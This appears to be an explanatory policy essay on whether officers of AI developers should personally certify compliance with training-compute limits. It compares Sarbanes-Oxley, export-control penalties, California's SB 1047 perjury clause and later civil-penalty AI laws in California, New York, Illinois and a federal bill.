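# Side effects of criminal certification duties on AI developers and where training is done

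## What a criminal certification duty asks of an AI developer

A criminal certification duty requires a named officer of a company to sign a statement that the company has complied with a rule, and makes it a crime to sign falsely. The United States has imposed such a duty on the heads of listed companies since 2002, and its export laws set similar penalties for false statements in signed paperwork. An international agreement limiting the training of artificial intelligence (AI) could require a senior officer of each developer to certify that the developer had kept within the limit, with prison as a possible penalty for lying. No such agreement is in force, so arguments about its effects on companies, researchers and countries rest on comparison with older laws.

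### What the agreement would limit, and what developers would declare

During training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside an AI model until the model performs well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles of a possible agreement around that count. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance.

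The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need prior approval. Smaller runs face no oversight. The ban would immediately restrict developers, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models of 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

The time a developer needs to reach the limit is the number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs about 10^15 operations a second under realistic but favourable conditions. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours.

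The draft therefore requires declarations about chips as well as runs. Before a run in the middle band starts, the verifier (the body that checks compliance) must receive the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total operations, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Every cluster larger than sixteen H100s or their equivalent goes on a register that lists the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. Governments update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before chips change hands or move. Operators may also have to declare what the chips are computing, and the verifier may rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match.

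All of these duties fall on states. They would reach a company only through the national law that puts the agreement into effect, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention reached American chemical firms through a 1998 act of Congress, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite. None of the fifteen articles requires an officer of a developer to certify anything. The draft does require each country to punish people who carry out forbidden research, but it leaves the choice of penalty to national law. It also protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations, though it does not make signing a false declaration an offence.

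The main studies of verification do not include certification by a developer's officers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checking: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Officer certification is not one of the six, nor is it among the weaker supplementary checks the paper describes, such as financial audits and satellite images. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) examines two ways of learning from a developer's personnel, interviews and whistleblowing, and neither involves a signed certificate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) combines self-reporting with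 physical inspection and an accounting of chip use, again without a personal signature. Certification has come closer to becoming law in domestic legislation than in international agreements, through early versions of California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill.

### What a signature would add

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs: confirming that declared computing was what the developer claimed, and confirming that there was no undeclared computing. The second is much harder, because a developer can open a declared run to inspection but, as Harack and colleagues point out, can hardly produce evidence that no other team is doing a run elsewhere.

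A developer could try to show compliance by accounting for every hour of chip time and showing that too little is left over for a violation. This is hard at large sites. Ten thousand H100s need about 1.2 days to perform 10^24 operations, which is 1.3 percent of their capacity over a 90-day reporting period. An accounting method with an error of 2 percent could miss a forbidden run of that size. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors to be imprecise in this way, and think they are best suited to cases where leaving a small fraction of chip use undeclared does little harm.

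Requiring a signature does not reduce that measurement error, but it gives an officer who must state that no other run took place a reason to find out, which means asking people who would know. If a hidden run later comes to light, prosecutors need to show only that the officer signed the statement in the state of mind the law forbids, not that the officer ordered the run. An officer who lied would also depend on many coworkers staying silent. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 model and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini family.

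Certification is a tool against a private developer that deceives its own government. It has a serious limit when the government is itself behind the hidden run, because its prosecutors will not charge the officer who covered for it. Harack and colleagues find a similar problem with an agreement that obliges staff to tell inspectors the truth. They conclude that the obligation alone is not sufficient reason to believe the staff, because a state that wants to cheat can choose who meets the inspectors and threaten the rest. Most of the verification literature deals with two rival states checking each other, which may be why it does not discuss certification.

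### The first model: Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies whose chief executives claimed not to know what was in the books. Two sections of the act require signatures, but they work differently.

Section 302, the longer certificate, applies to companies that file periodic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The principal executive officer and the principal financial officer, or whoever performs those functions, must sign it, according to the official text in GovInfo's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*. Each signs separately, using SEC wording that nobody may change, as the law firm note Dorsey & Whitney's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2002) explains. A company cannot avoid the duty by moving its legal home abroad, according to the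 summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7241*.

The officer first states that he or she has reviewed the report. The officer then states, "based on the officer's knowledge", that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition in all material respects. The remaining statements cover the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures that bring accurate information to the officers who sign. Those officers accept responsibility for the controls. They also confirm that they have evaluated the controls, disclosed significant changes in them, and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

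Section 302 carries no prison term of its own. The SEC enforces it through civil proceedings. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020) reports that the SEC seldom brings such cases without an underlying fraud or serious accounting irregularity.

The prison terms are in section 906, which is part of the federal criminal code. Under the text in vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must state in writing that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and that its contents fairly present the company's finances. According to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

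The two levels differ little. Both require that the officer knew the report fell short, and the higher level adds only the word "willfully", which the section does not define. In American criminal law, the word usually means that a person knew the conduct was unlawful. A chief executive who certifies that a report complies, knowing that it does not, would very likely also know that this is illegal.

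At an AI developer, the first signer would again be the chief executive. The second would presumably be whoever controls the computing budget, since that person is responsible for the chips roughly as a finance chief is responsible for the money. The analogy is weaker for what they would certify. Company accounts rest on detailed standards and on outside auditors who test them, and a signer certifies only that they are right "in all material respects". No comparable profession exists for counting training operations, and a limit of 10^24 makes no allowance for immaterial errors. The signer may also have to decide whether training that stops and resumes from the saved model a month later is one run or two, and the definitions in the draft by Scher and colleagues contain no explicit rule for adding the two together.

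### The second model: export controls

American export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. They also cover sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The required signatures apply to individual transactions. An exporter works out how the rules classify the item, then checks its destination, recipient and intended use. If the item needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, and vouches for the facts in the application. For most licensed shipments, someone must then file an electronic declaration with the government describing the goods, their value and the recipient.

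The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it unlawful to export without a required licence or to make a false or misleading statement or certification in an export control document. A wilful violation of either kind carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Under a separate statute, anyone who knowingly files false information in an electronic export declaration faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to five years in prison for each violation.

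The State Department's export rules for military goods come closest to requiring a designated signer. A company that applies for licences must appoint an "empowered official", an employee with authority over policy or management who has written power to sign applications. The official must understand the export laws and the liability for breaking them. The official also has independent authority to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, to verify the accuracy of the application, and to refuse to sign without suffering for it. Wilfully making an untrue statement in such an application, or wilfully omitting a material fact, again carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

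An AI agreement could use either pattern, but the risks to the signer would be quite different. A certificate for a single declared run resembles an export licence application, because the officer has one project to check, with a team, a budget and a log. A quarterly certificate that the developer carried out no forbidden run resembles Sarbanes-Oxley, because it covers the whole company, including anything the officer has not heard about. Only the quarterly certificate would help with undeclared training, but it should also worry a careful executive more.

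### What the signer has to know

The signer's criminal risk depends mostly on the knowledge standard, the state of mind that makes a false certificate a crime. Suppose a developer's chief technology officer signs a statement on 31 March that no training run in the past quarter exceeded 10^24 operations. In fact, one run used 1.3 × 10^24, with 8 × 10^23 on the company's own chips and 5 × 10^23 on a cluster rented from a cloud provider.

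Suppose first that this was an honest error. The company's logging software did not record the rented cluster, the officer asked the right people, and every document showed a total of 8 × 10^23. The certificate is false, but the officer believed it. This is not a crime under a knowing or wilful standard. Nor is it a crime under a reckless standard, because recklessness in its usual American definition means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the officer was aware of none. The officer would be guilty only under strict liability, which ignores state of mind. If the certificate copied the wording of section 302 and was limited to the officer's knowledge, it would be true. The developer would still have broken the limit and could face consequences of its own.

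Now suppose that an engineer had written in early March to warn that the log left out rented chips and that the run might be over the limit. The officer read the message, meant to follow it up, and signed without doing so. This is a crime under a reckless standard but probably not under a knowing one, since the officer suspected the truth but did not know it. Prosecutors could still try to prove wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Forgetting to reply does not meet that test, though telling the engineer to keep the figures out of writing very likely would. Commerce Department export regulations go somewhat further and define knowledge to include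 awareness of a high probability that a fact exists, which a court may infer from conscious disregard of known facts.

In the last version, the officer has seen the figure of 1.3 × 10^24 and signs anyway. That is knowing under any definition, and a prosecutor would also charge it as wilful, arguing that an officer who certifies compliance with a limit is aware that the limit is law. The case is more doubtful if the officer knew the total but sincerely but wrongly believed that the run was exempt (the draft agreement allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology). Under section 906, that officer has a defence even at the lower level, which requires knowledge that the report fails the legal requirements. The officer would, however, be guilty under a statute that required only knowledge of the total.

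So the choice between "knowing" and "reckless" matters little for an officer who lied or for a careful one whose staff made a mistake. It mainly determines whether an officer who had a warning and did not ask about it is criminally liable. Much of the dispute over side effects is about how many executives fear ending up in that position, or fear that a prosecutor will use hindsight to claim they were in it.

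Sub-certification is a standard way for companies to manage this fear. Lower managers sign internal statements about the parts of the business they run, and the certifying officer relies on them. At an AI developer, the head of each cluster might certify its usage log, each research lead the list of runs, and the purchasing department the computing rented from outside, which would have caught the mistake in the invented case. A practitioner's guide, FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, advises that a certifying officer should be able to give a basis for believing each statement in a report, and a file of sub-certificates is the obvious basis. But the file can also be used against the officer, because an exception noted by a manager is evidence that the warning reached the officer.

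A legislature can also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects signers who met stated conditions, such as good faith and a reasonable inquiry. Its value depends on the standard of liability. Under a knowing standard, an officer who made an honest error is already innocent, so a safe harbour mainly helps end an investigation sooner. Under a recklessness standard, it lets officers know in advance how much inquiry is enough. Under strict liability, it would be their only defence.

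### The four feared side effects

Critics of criminal certification expect capable executives to refuse jobs that require them to sign, and those who do sign to report so much more than required that the verifier can no longer pick out what matters. They also expect research to slow down as lawyers and managers check each experiment before it runs. Finally, they expect frontier training to move to countries outside the agreement, though the draft by Scher and colleagues would try to keep AI chips from reaching those countries.

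## The case that criminal certification backfires

Critics argue that criminal certification will lead the officer who signs to block projects that the company, and perhaps the public, has good reason to want. Most of the gain from a successful training run goes to the shareholders, but the officer may face prosecution if the certificate turns out to be false. The company can pay a fine, and often the officer's legal bills, but it cannot serve a prison sentence on the officer's behalf.

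Suppose, hypothetically, that a training run that looks lawful is worth $100 million to a developer, and that the officer who must certify it owns 0.1 percent of the shares. The officer's share of the gain is $100,000. If the lawyers see a 1 in 200 chance of prosecution, and the officer considers prosecution as bad as losing $30 million, the officer's expected loss is $150,000. The officer refuses to sign, although the run is worth several hundred times that much to the company. A founder who owned 10 percent would gain $10 million and would sign, so the argument is stronger for hired executives than for founders, who still run some AI developers. A developer could offer a hired officer a bonus for signing, but a prosecutor would present the bonus as a motive to lie.

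### How one premise leads to four side effects

An officer who thinks this way may decline the job. The most capable executives have the most alternatives, and the most careful take the legal risk most seriously, so the duty could drive away the people whose certifications would be most reliable.

Those who do sign have a reason to declare more than necessary, because an omission can make the certificate false, and the work created by extra material falls almost entirely on the verifier who has to read it. Economists have modelled the same incentive in banks' reports of suspicious payments.

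Criminal certification slows research because the signer is blamed if a run crosses the limit but not if excess caution prevents a discovery. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a run of 9 × 10^23 operations is lawful once inspectors approve it. But a signer who thinks the true total could be 20 percent above the company's count would worry that the run might reach 1.08 × 10^24, which is over the limit, and might cap every run at 8 × 10^23.

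Finally, a company could remove the signer's risk entirely by training in a country that is not party to the agreement, provided the law does not apply to the company's conduct abroad. Training at home would leave some risk, however careful the company was.

Uncertainty about the rule makes each effect worse. A driver facing a fixed speed limit can stay slightly below it and gains no extra protection by going slower, but one who must keep to a "reasonable" speed has no obvious point at which to stop slowing down. Many proposed AI rules are closer to the "reasonable" standard, because researchers disagree about what harm a model could do and which safeguards are enough. Officers who cannot tell whether a statement is true cannot judge how risky their job is or what they can safely leave undeclared. Every doubtful experiment needs a legal opinion, and moving abroad becomes a way to avoid the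 uncertainty as well as the duty itself.

### What SB 1047 asked officers to sign

The closest real case is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill set no ceiling on training. It required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms" such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. It first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or of similar ability, and a later version covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would send their paperwork to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

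The March 2024 version of the bill contained two main certificates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the model. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to take a series of precautions and submit an annual certificate of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

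The March version also had a narrow safe harbour. A developer that wrongly but in good faith judged its model harmless still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

The California Chamber of Commerce called certifying a model before training a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted the point. In June, its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described it as confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist, and proposed abolishing the exemption. The good-faith rule was dropped too, because it protected only developers that had claimed the exemption.

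The committee kept the annual certificate under penalty of perjury but now required the signer to explain how they had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed and the contact details of any outside parties relied on. Another certificate, also under penalty of perjury, was due within 30 days of a model's first release. Only the certificates carried a criminal risk. For breaches of the other duties, the developer faced civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations.

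The annual certificate was an unqualified statement of compliance, whereas section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley limits certification to what the officer knows. The requirements included safeguards "appropriate in light of the risks", so the signer was vouching for a judgement about safety. Under an agreement that limits training, the signer would mostly be certifying a number, so complaints about vagueness would apply only to questions such as whether two bursts of training count as one run.

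### Objections to the perjury clause

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made the over-caution argument most fully in his open letter *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). He wrote that developers faced "what feels like a huge personal risk". The certificate had to describe the harms a model might reasonably cause, but leading researchers did not know what those were. Ng asked how a team could then declare under penalty of perjury that it had met the requirement. He expected some developers to withhold their most advanced products and others to hire expensive lawyers, partly because relying on expert advice helps to show that a signer had no intent to lie.

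Ng also imagined a prosecutor persuading a jury, years later, that safeguards chosen in good faith had not been "reasonable". This confuses two parts of the bill. Whether safeguards were reasonable was a question for a civil case against the developer, while a perjury trial would depend on what the signer believed when signing. Still, an executive could easily have read the bill the same way, and the over-caution argument is about what executives fear.

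Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, claimed in a letter also signed by about 140 start-ups that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) listed possible imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities among the bill's "excessively harsh penalties".

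In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress called threats of perjury "a surefire way to force developers to flee California" and noted that the state punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. The group also objected that anyone developing a covered model would have to certify its safety before testing it. This overstated even the early text of the bill, which let a developer train a model without the certificate if it took the required precautions.

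Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, asked what lying would mean when nobody can be sure that a model is safe. In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he noted that the Frontier Model Division would draft proposed jury instructions addressing how rigorous a developer's safety plan was compared with its competitors' plans. He took these to be for perjury trials. The Senate Judiciary Committee had described them as being for lawsuits by people injured by a model, though the bill's later text referred more broadly to violations of the section that contained the certificates. Ball also reported that the Senate's fiscal analysis had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses.

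Ng and Chamber of Progress warned of slower research, withheld products and departures from California. Neither predicted that executives would refuse to serve as signers or that the regulator would receive too many reports.

### Objections to the whole bill

Much of the opposition was unrelated to the signature. Ng thought the state should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. He also feared the bill would shut out open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use and modify and often have no revenue to pay for lawyers. Y Combinator wanted responsibility to rest with the people who misuse a model, and it opposed the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favoured large companies and might violate the constitutional protection of speech.

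All of OpenAI's objections belong in this group. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, set them out in a letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), dated 21 August, six days after Wiener announced the removal of the perjury penalty. Kwon argued that the federal government should set the rules for the most advanced models, and warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He did not mention perjury or certification. Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill".

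Kwon's letter weakens the link that Chamber of Progress drew between perjury and relocation, because the bill no longer carried a prison penalty when OpenAI predicted that it would cause departures. Whether companies carry out such threats is a separate question.

### The reply that mistakes are not perjury

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim that developers could be jailed for unforeseen misuse "categorically false". Perjury, he wrote, requires an intentional lie, as it does on a tax return or a driver's licence application. A good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model's performance would not qualify. He also rejected the relocation argument, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. An international agreement would not automatically apply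 to a developer that both trains and sells its models in countries that have not joined.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) agreed with Wiener about the law. A perjury conviction in California requires that the defendant wilfully stated as true something they knew to be false. Brookings added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. It acknowledged the critics' worry that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a developer. But if convictions are so rare that signers had little to fear from the clause, it would also have done little to deter lies, unless executives greatly overestimated the risk.

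Section 125 of California's Penal Code, which neither Wiener nor Brookings addressed, supports the critics. It treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An honest but mistaken belief is still a defence, so the reply to Y Combinator holds. But an officer who had real doubts about a developer's safeguards and signed an unqualified statement of compliance anyway would have been less safe from prosecution than Wiener's letter implied. The officer who signs after reading an engineer's warning about rented chips is in much the same position. Limiting the certificate to the officer's knowledge and belief would have removed most of this risk.

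### Removal and veto

Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division on 15 August 2024. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, explained that certifications would become "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state's attorney general subject to existing law on false documents. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence cases, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk that the earlier text required.

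The sponsors did not concede that the clause would have made executives too cautious. Calvin presented the amendments as a response to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. The press release announcing them said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury provision and that a civil penalty was enough to deter lying to the government. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are rare.

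Removing the clause won over few of the bill's opponents. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI called the amendments "more about optics than substance", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups acknowledged that the amendments had touched on perjury but still strongly opposed the bill, mainly over liability for what others do with a model, vague definitions and the duties on data centres. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, became more favourable and told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs (Brice, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, 2024). But its main published request had been that the state act against developers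 after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and the amendments had also moved in that direction.

Legislators had not treated the perjury penalty as a fatal flaw, since the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 while it still contained the penalty. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Between the votes, the campaign against the bill had grown and much else in the text had changed, so the drop in support cannot be attributed to any one amendment.

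Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention perjury or certification, and wrote that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors".

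Within a few months, opponents had turned a penalty for lying into a widely repeated claim that people could be jailed for honest mistakes, and the sponsors dropped the clause rather than keep defending it. Anyone who proposes a similar duty under an international agreement can expect the same fight, even if the knowledge standard is carefully drafted. How developers would have behaved under the clause is unknown, because no chief technology officer ever had to decide whether to sign. The people who predicted that developers would stall or leave were campaigning to defeat the bill.

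## The case for personal penalties, and the case for civil penalties on the company

Supporters of personal criminal penalties can accept that some executives will refuse to sign or be too cautious, and still want the duty. They argue that a fine is too weak to keep a very rich company honest, and that a hidden training run could do far more harm than some unnecessary caution. Supporters of civil penalties also want developers to have a strong reason to tell the truth, but they would fine the company rather than imprison its officers. American AI laws passed since the veto of SB 1047 have mostly used civil penalties.

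### Why a fine may not be enough

A company that weighs costs against gains will obey a rule only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of detection, is larger than the gain from breaking it. If a hidden training run is worth $100 million to a developer and the verifier has a 1 in 5 chance of finding it, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that succeeded SB 1047, allows at most $1 million per violation. At those odds, the expected fine for a single violation would be at most $200,000, which a developer could treat as a cost of doing business.

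Legislators could raise the maximum fine, but the fine needed to deter a developer may be more than it can pay. If the developer expected the run to put it ahead of all its rivals, the gain might be $10 billion. With a 1 in 20 chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion, which few companies could pay. The legal scholar John Coffee called this problem the deterrence trap in 1981. Once a fine exceeds everything the company owns, raising it further adds no deterrence. A ruinous fine would also hurt employees and customers who had no part in the decision, which gives courts a reason not to impose it. And the executives who ordered the run may have left with their bonuses long before the company pays.

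The threat of prison can deter an officer even when prosecution is unlikely. The hired officer in the critics' example owned 0.1 percent of the developer, and so would gain about $100,000 from a hidden training run worth $100 million. Even a 1 in 300 chance of prosecution would cancel that gain.

The same officer refused a lawful run because the chance of prosecution seemed to be 1 in 200. If an honest signer's chance were really 1 in 2,000, the expected loss would fall from $150,000 to $15,000 and the officer would sign. The case for personal penalties therefore depends on liars facing a much higher risk of prosecution than honest signers, and on executives believing this. A knowledge standard is meant to create that difference in risk.

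### What a signature does inside the company

Without a certification duty, a chief executive who suspects that a research team is renting chips off the books may be better off not asking. Having to sign a certificate makes staying ignorant risky, because a signer who has accepted responsibility for internal controls, as under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, can no longer say that record-keeping was somebody else's job.

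The signer also has the authority to get answers. A research team under pressure to finish a model might ignore a compliance manager who asks for the logs of every rented cluster, but it is less likely to ignore a chief executive who needs them before signing. Supporters see this as the main benefit of the duty, because the checks happen every quarter even if no one is ever prosecuted.

An officer who signs a certification can no longer claim to have had no duty to find out the facts. But under a knowing standard the officer can still plead ignorance, because a prosecutor has to prove what the officer knew.

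### How good the evidence for deterrence is

Lacey, George and Stoltenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*, looked for evidence in an older law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Congress passed it after investigators found that the aircraft maker Lockheed and other companies had used false accounts to hide bribes to foreign officials. The act required companies to keep accurate records and maintain accounting controls. Sarbanes-Oxley placed similar duties on chief executives and finance chiefs personally. The record of the 1977 act might therefore show how effective a duty on the company can be by itself.

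Lacey and colleagues trace further bribery episodes at Lockheed between 1986 and 1992 and again in 1995. These episodes fit the view that duties on a company are too weak, but Lockheed is only one company, and a notorious one. The 1977 act also allowed courts to imprison individuals who paid bribes, so Lockheed's later conduct counts against personal penalties as well. The article also considers a drop in corporate fraud cases after 2002. Certification may have contributed to the drop, but so may the end of the stock market boom, and a count of cases misses undetected fraud.

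The first trial of a chief executive under the certification provisions was under way when the article appeared in March 2005. Prosecutors accused Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, of directing a fraud that added at least $1.4 billion of invented earnings to the company's accounts. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, and one of them, Weston Smith, had admitted to certifying a false report. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in June the jury acquitted him on every count.

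The certificate had therefore helped to convict an officer who worked closely with the books, but not the chief executive, Scrushy, who used the kind of ignorance defence Congress had wanted to end. A recklessness standard would have made his defence harder, but it would also worry careful executives more.

Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. If that holds for executives, a 20-year maximum sentence that prosecutors rarely use may deter less than a short one backed by regular inspections. A verifier that is bad at finding undeclared training runs would weaken both personal penalties and company fines.

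### The case for fining the company

The company receives the profit from a training run and would also pay the fine, so it can weigh one against the other in a way that a hired officer cannot. Suppose the maximum fine is $1 billion and two runs are each worth $100 million. The first looks lawful but has a 1 in 200 chance of turning out to be a violation, so its expected fine is $5 million. The second is a hidden violation with a 1 in 5 chance of detection, so its expected fine is $200 million. The company would go ahead with the first run and drop the second, while an officer afraid of prison might block both.

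The company can also choose how to avoid the fine, and it does not need to find an executive willing to risk prison. It might buy better logging software, pay managers for accurate records, or dismiss people who hide things.

Civil penalties are also easier to enforce. The government has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. And the law can penalise a company for a false statement even if no single employee knew it was false. If a developer's logs leave out a rented cluster because nobody connected the two systems, the company has been careless even though there may be no guilty officer. SB 53 exempts a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so a company can still be penalised for an honest but careless mistake. An officer would not be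 liable for the same mistake under a law that punishes only knowingly false statements.

The fine can also encourage a company to correct its mistakes. If each day of a continuing violation counts separately, a developer saves money by fixing a false report quickly. By contrast, an officer who corrects a false certificate may give a prosecutor evidence, unless the law includes a safe harbour for prompt corrections.

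All of this depends on fines being large enough, and the recent laws set them far below the level in the example.

### What recent AI laws chose

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

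In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would override the main duties in all three state laws. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

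The comparison below draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of the four limits how much compute developers can use for training. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and require larger developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents.

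| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Introduced July 2026; in committee in September |
| Who is liable | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | All developers of covered models, with extra duties for larger ones; anyone bound by an emergency order |
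| For what | Missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking the developer's own framework | Same as California | Same, plus failing to get an audit | Similar breaches, plus failures over audits and outside assessments; breaching an emergency order |
| Main maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaching an emergency order |
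| Good-faith exception | For false statements, if also reasonable | Same as California | Same as California | Same test, but only for the reports published with new models |
| Developer's officer must sign | No | No | No; the lead auditor signs | No; auditors and outside assessors sign |
| Criminal provision | None | None | None | Up to 10 years in prison for wilfully breaching an emergency order or directing a breach |

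California and New York both reduced the penalties they first proposed. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the reduction as bringing them closer to California's. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may cost the developer more. But if developers break these laws, that will show little about how they would behave under a large fine.

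The federal bill is tougher. Its top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For a developer at that spending minimum, which comes to about $9 million a day, a violation costing $1 million a day would add around 11 percent. Breaching an emergency order could cost that developer more per day than it spends on AI. The bill is also stricter about some statements. A top-tier developer is liable for a material misrepresentation in its response to an outside assessment, and the text does not require that the developer knew the statement was false.

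### Signatures and prison in the civil laws

Illinois and the federal bill use personal signatures, but from people outside the company. In Illinois, the lead auditor certifies the results of a yearly audit, which must examine whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety duties. The federal bill requires a similar audit and, for the largest developers, an assessment at least every six months by a licensed organisation. That organisation's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. The organisation could lose its licence if an assessor lies, but the bill's civil penalties for misrepresentation apply only to the developer.

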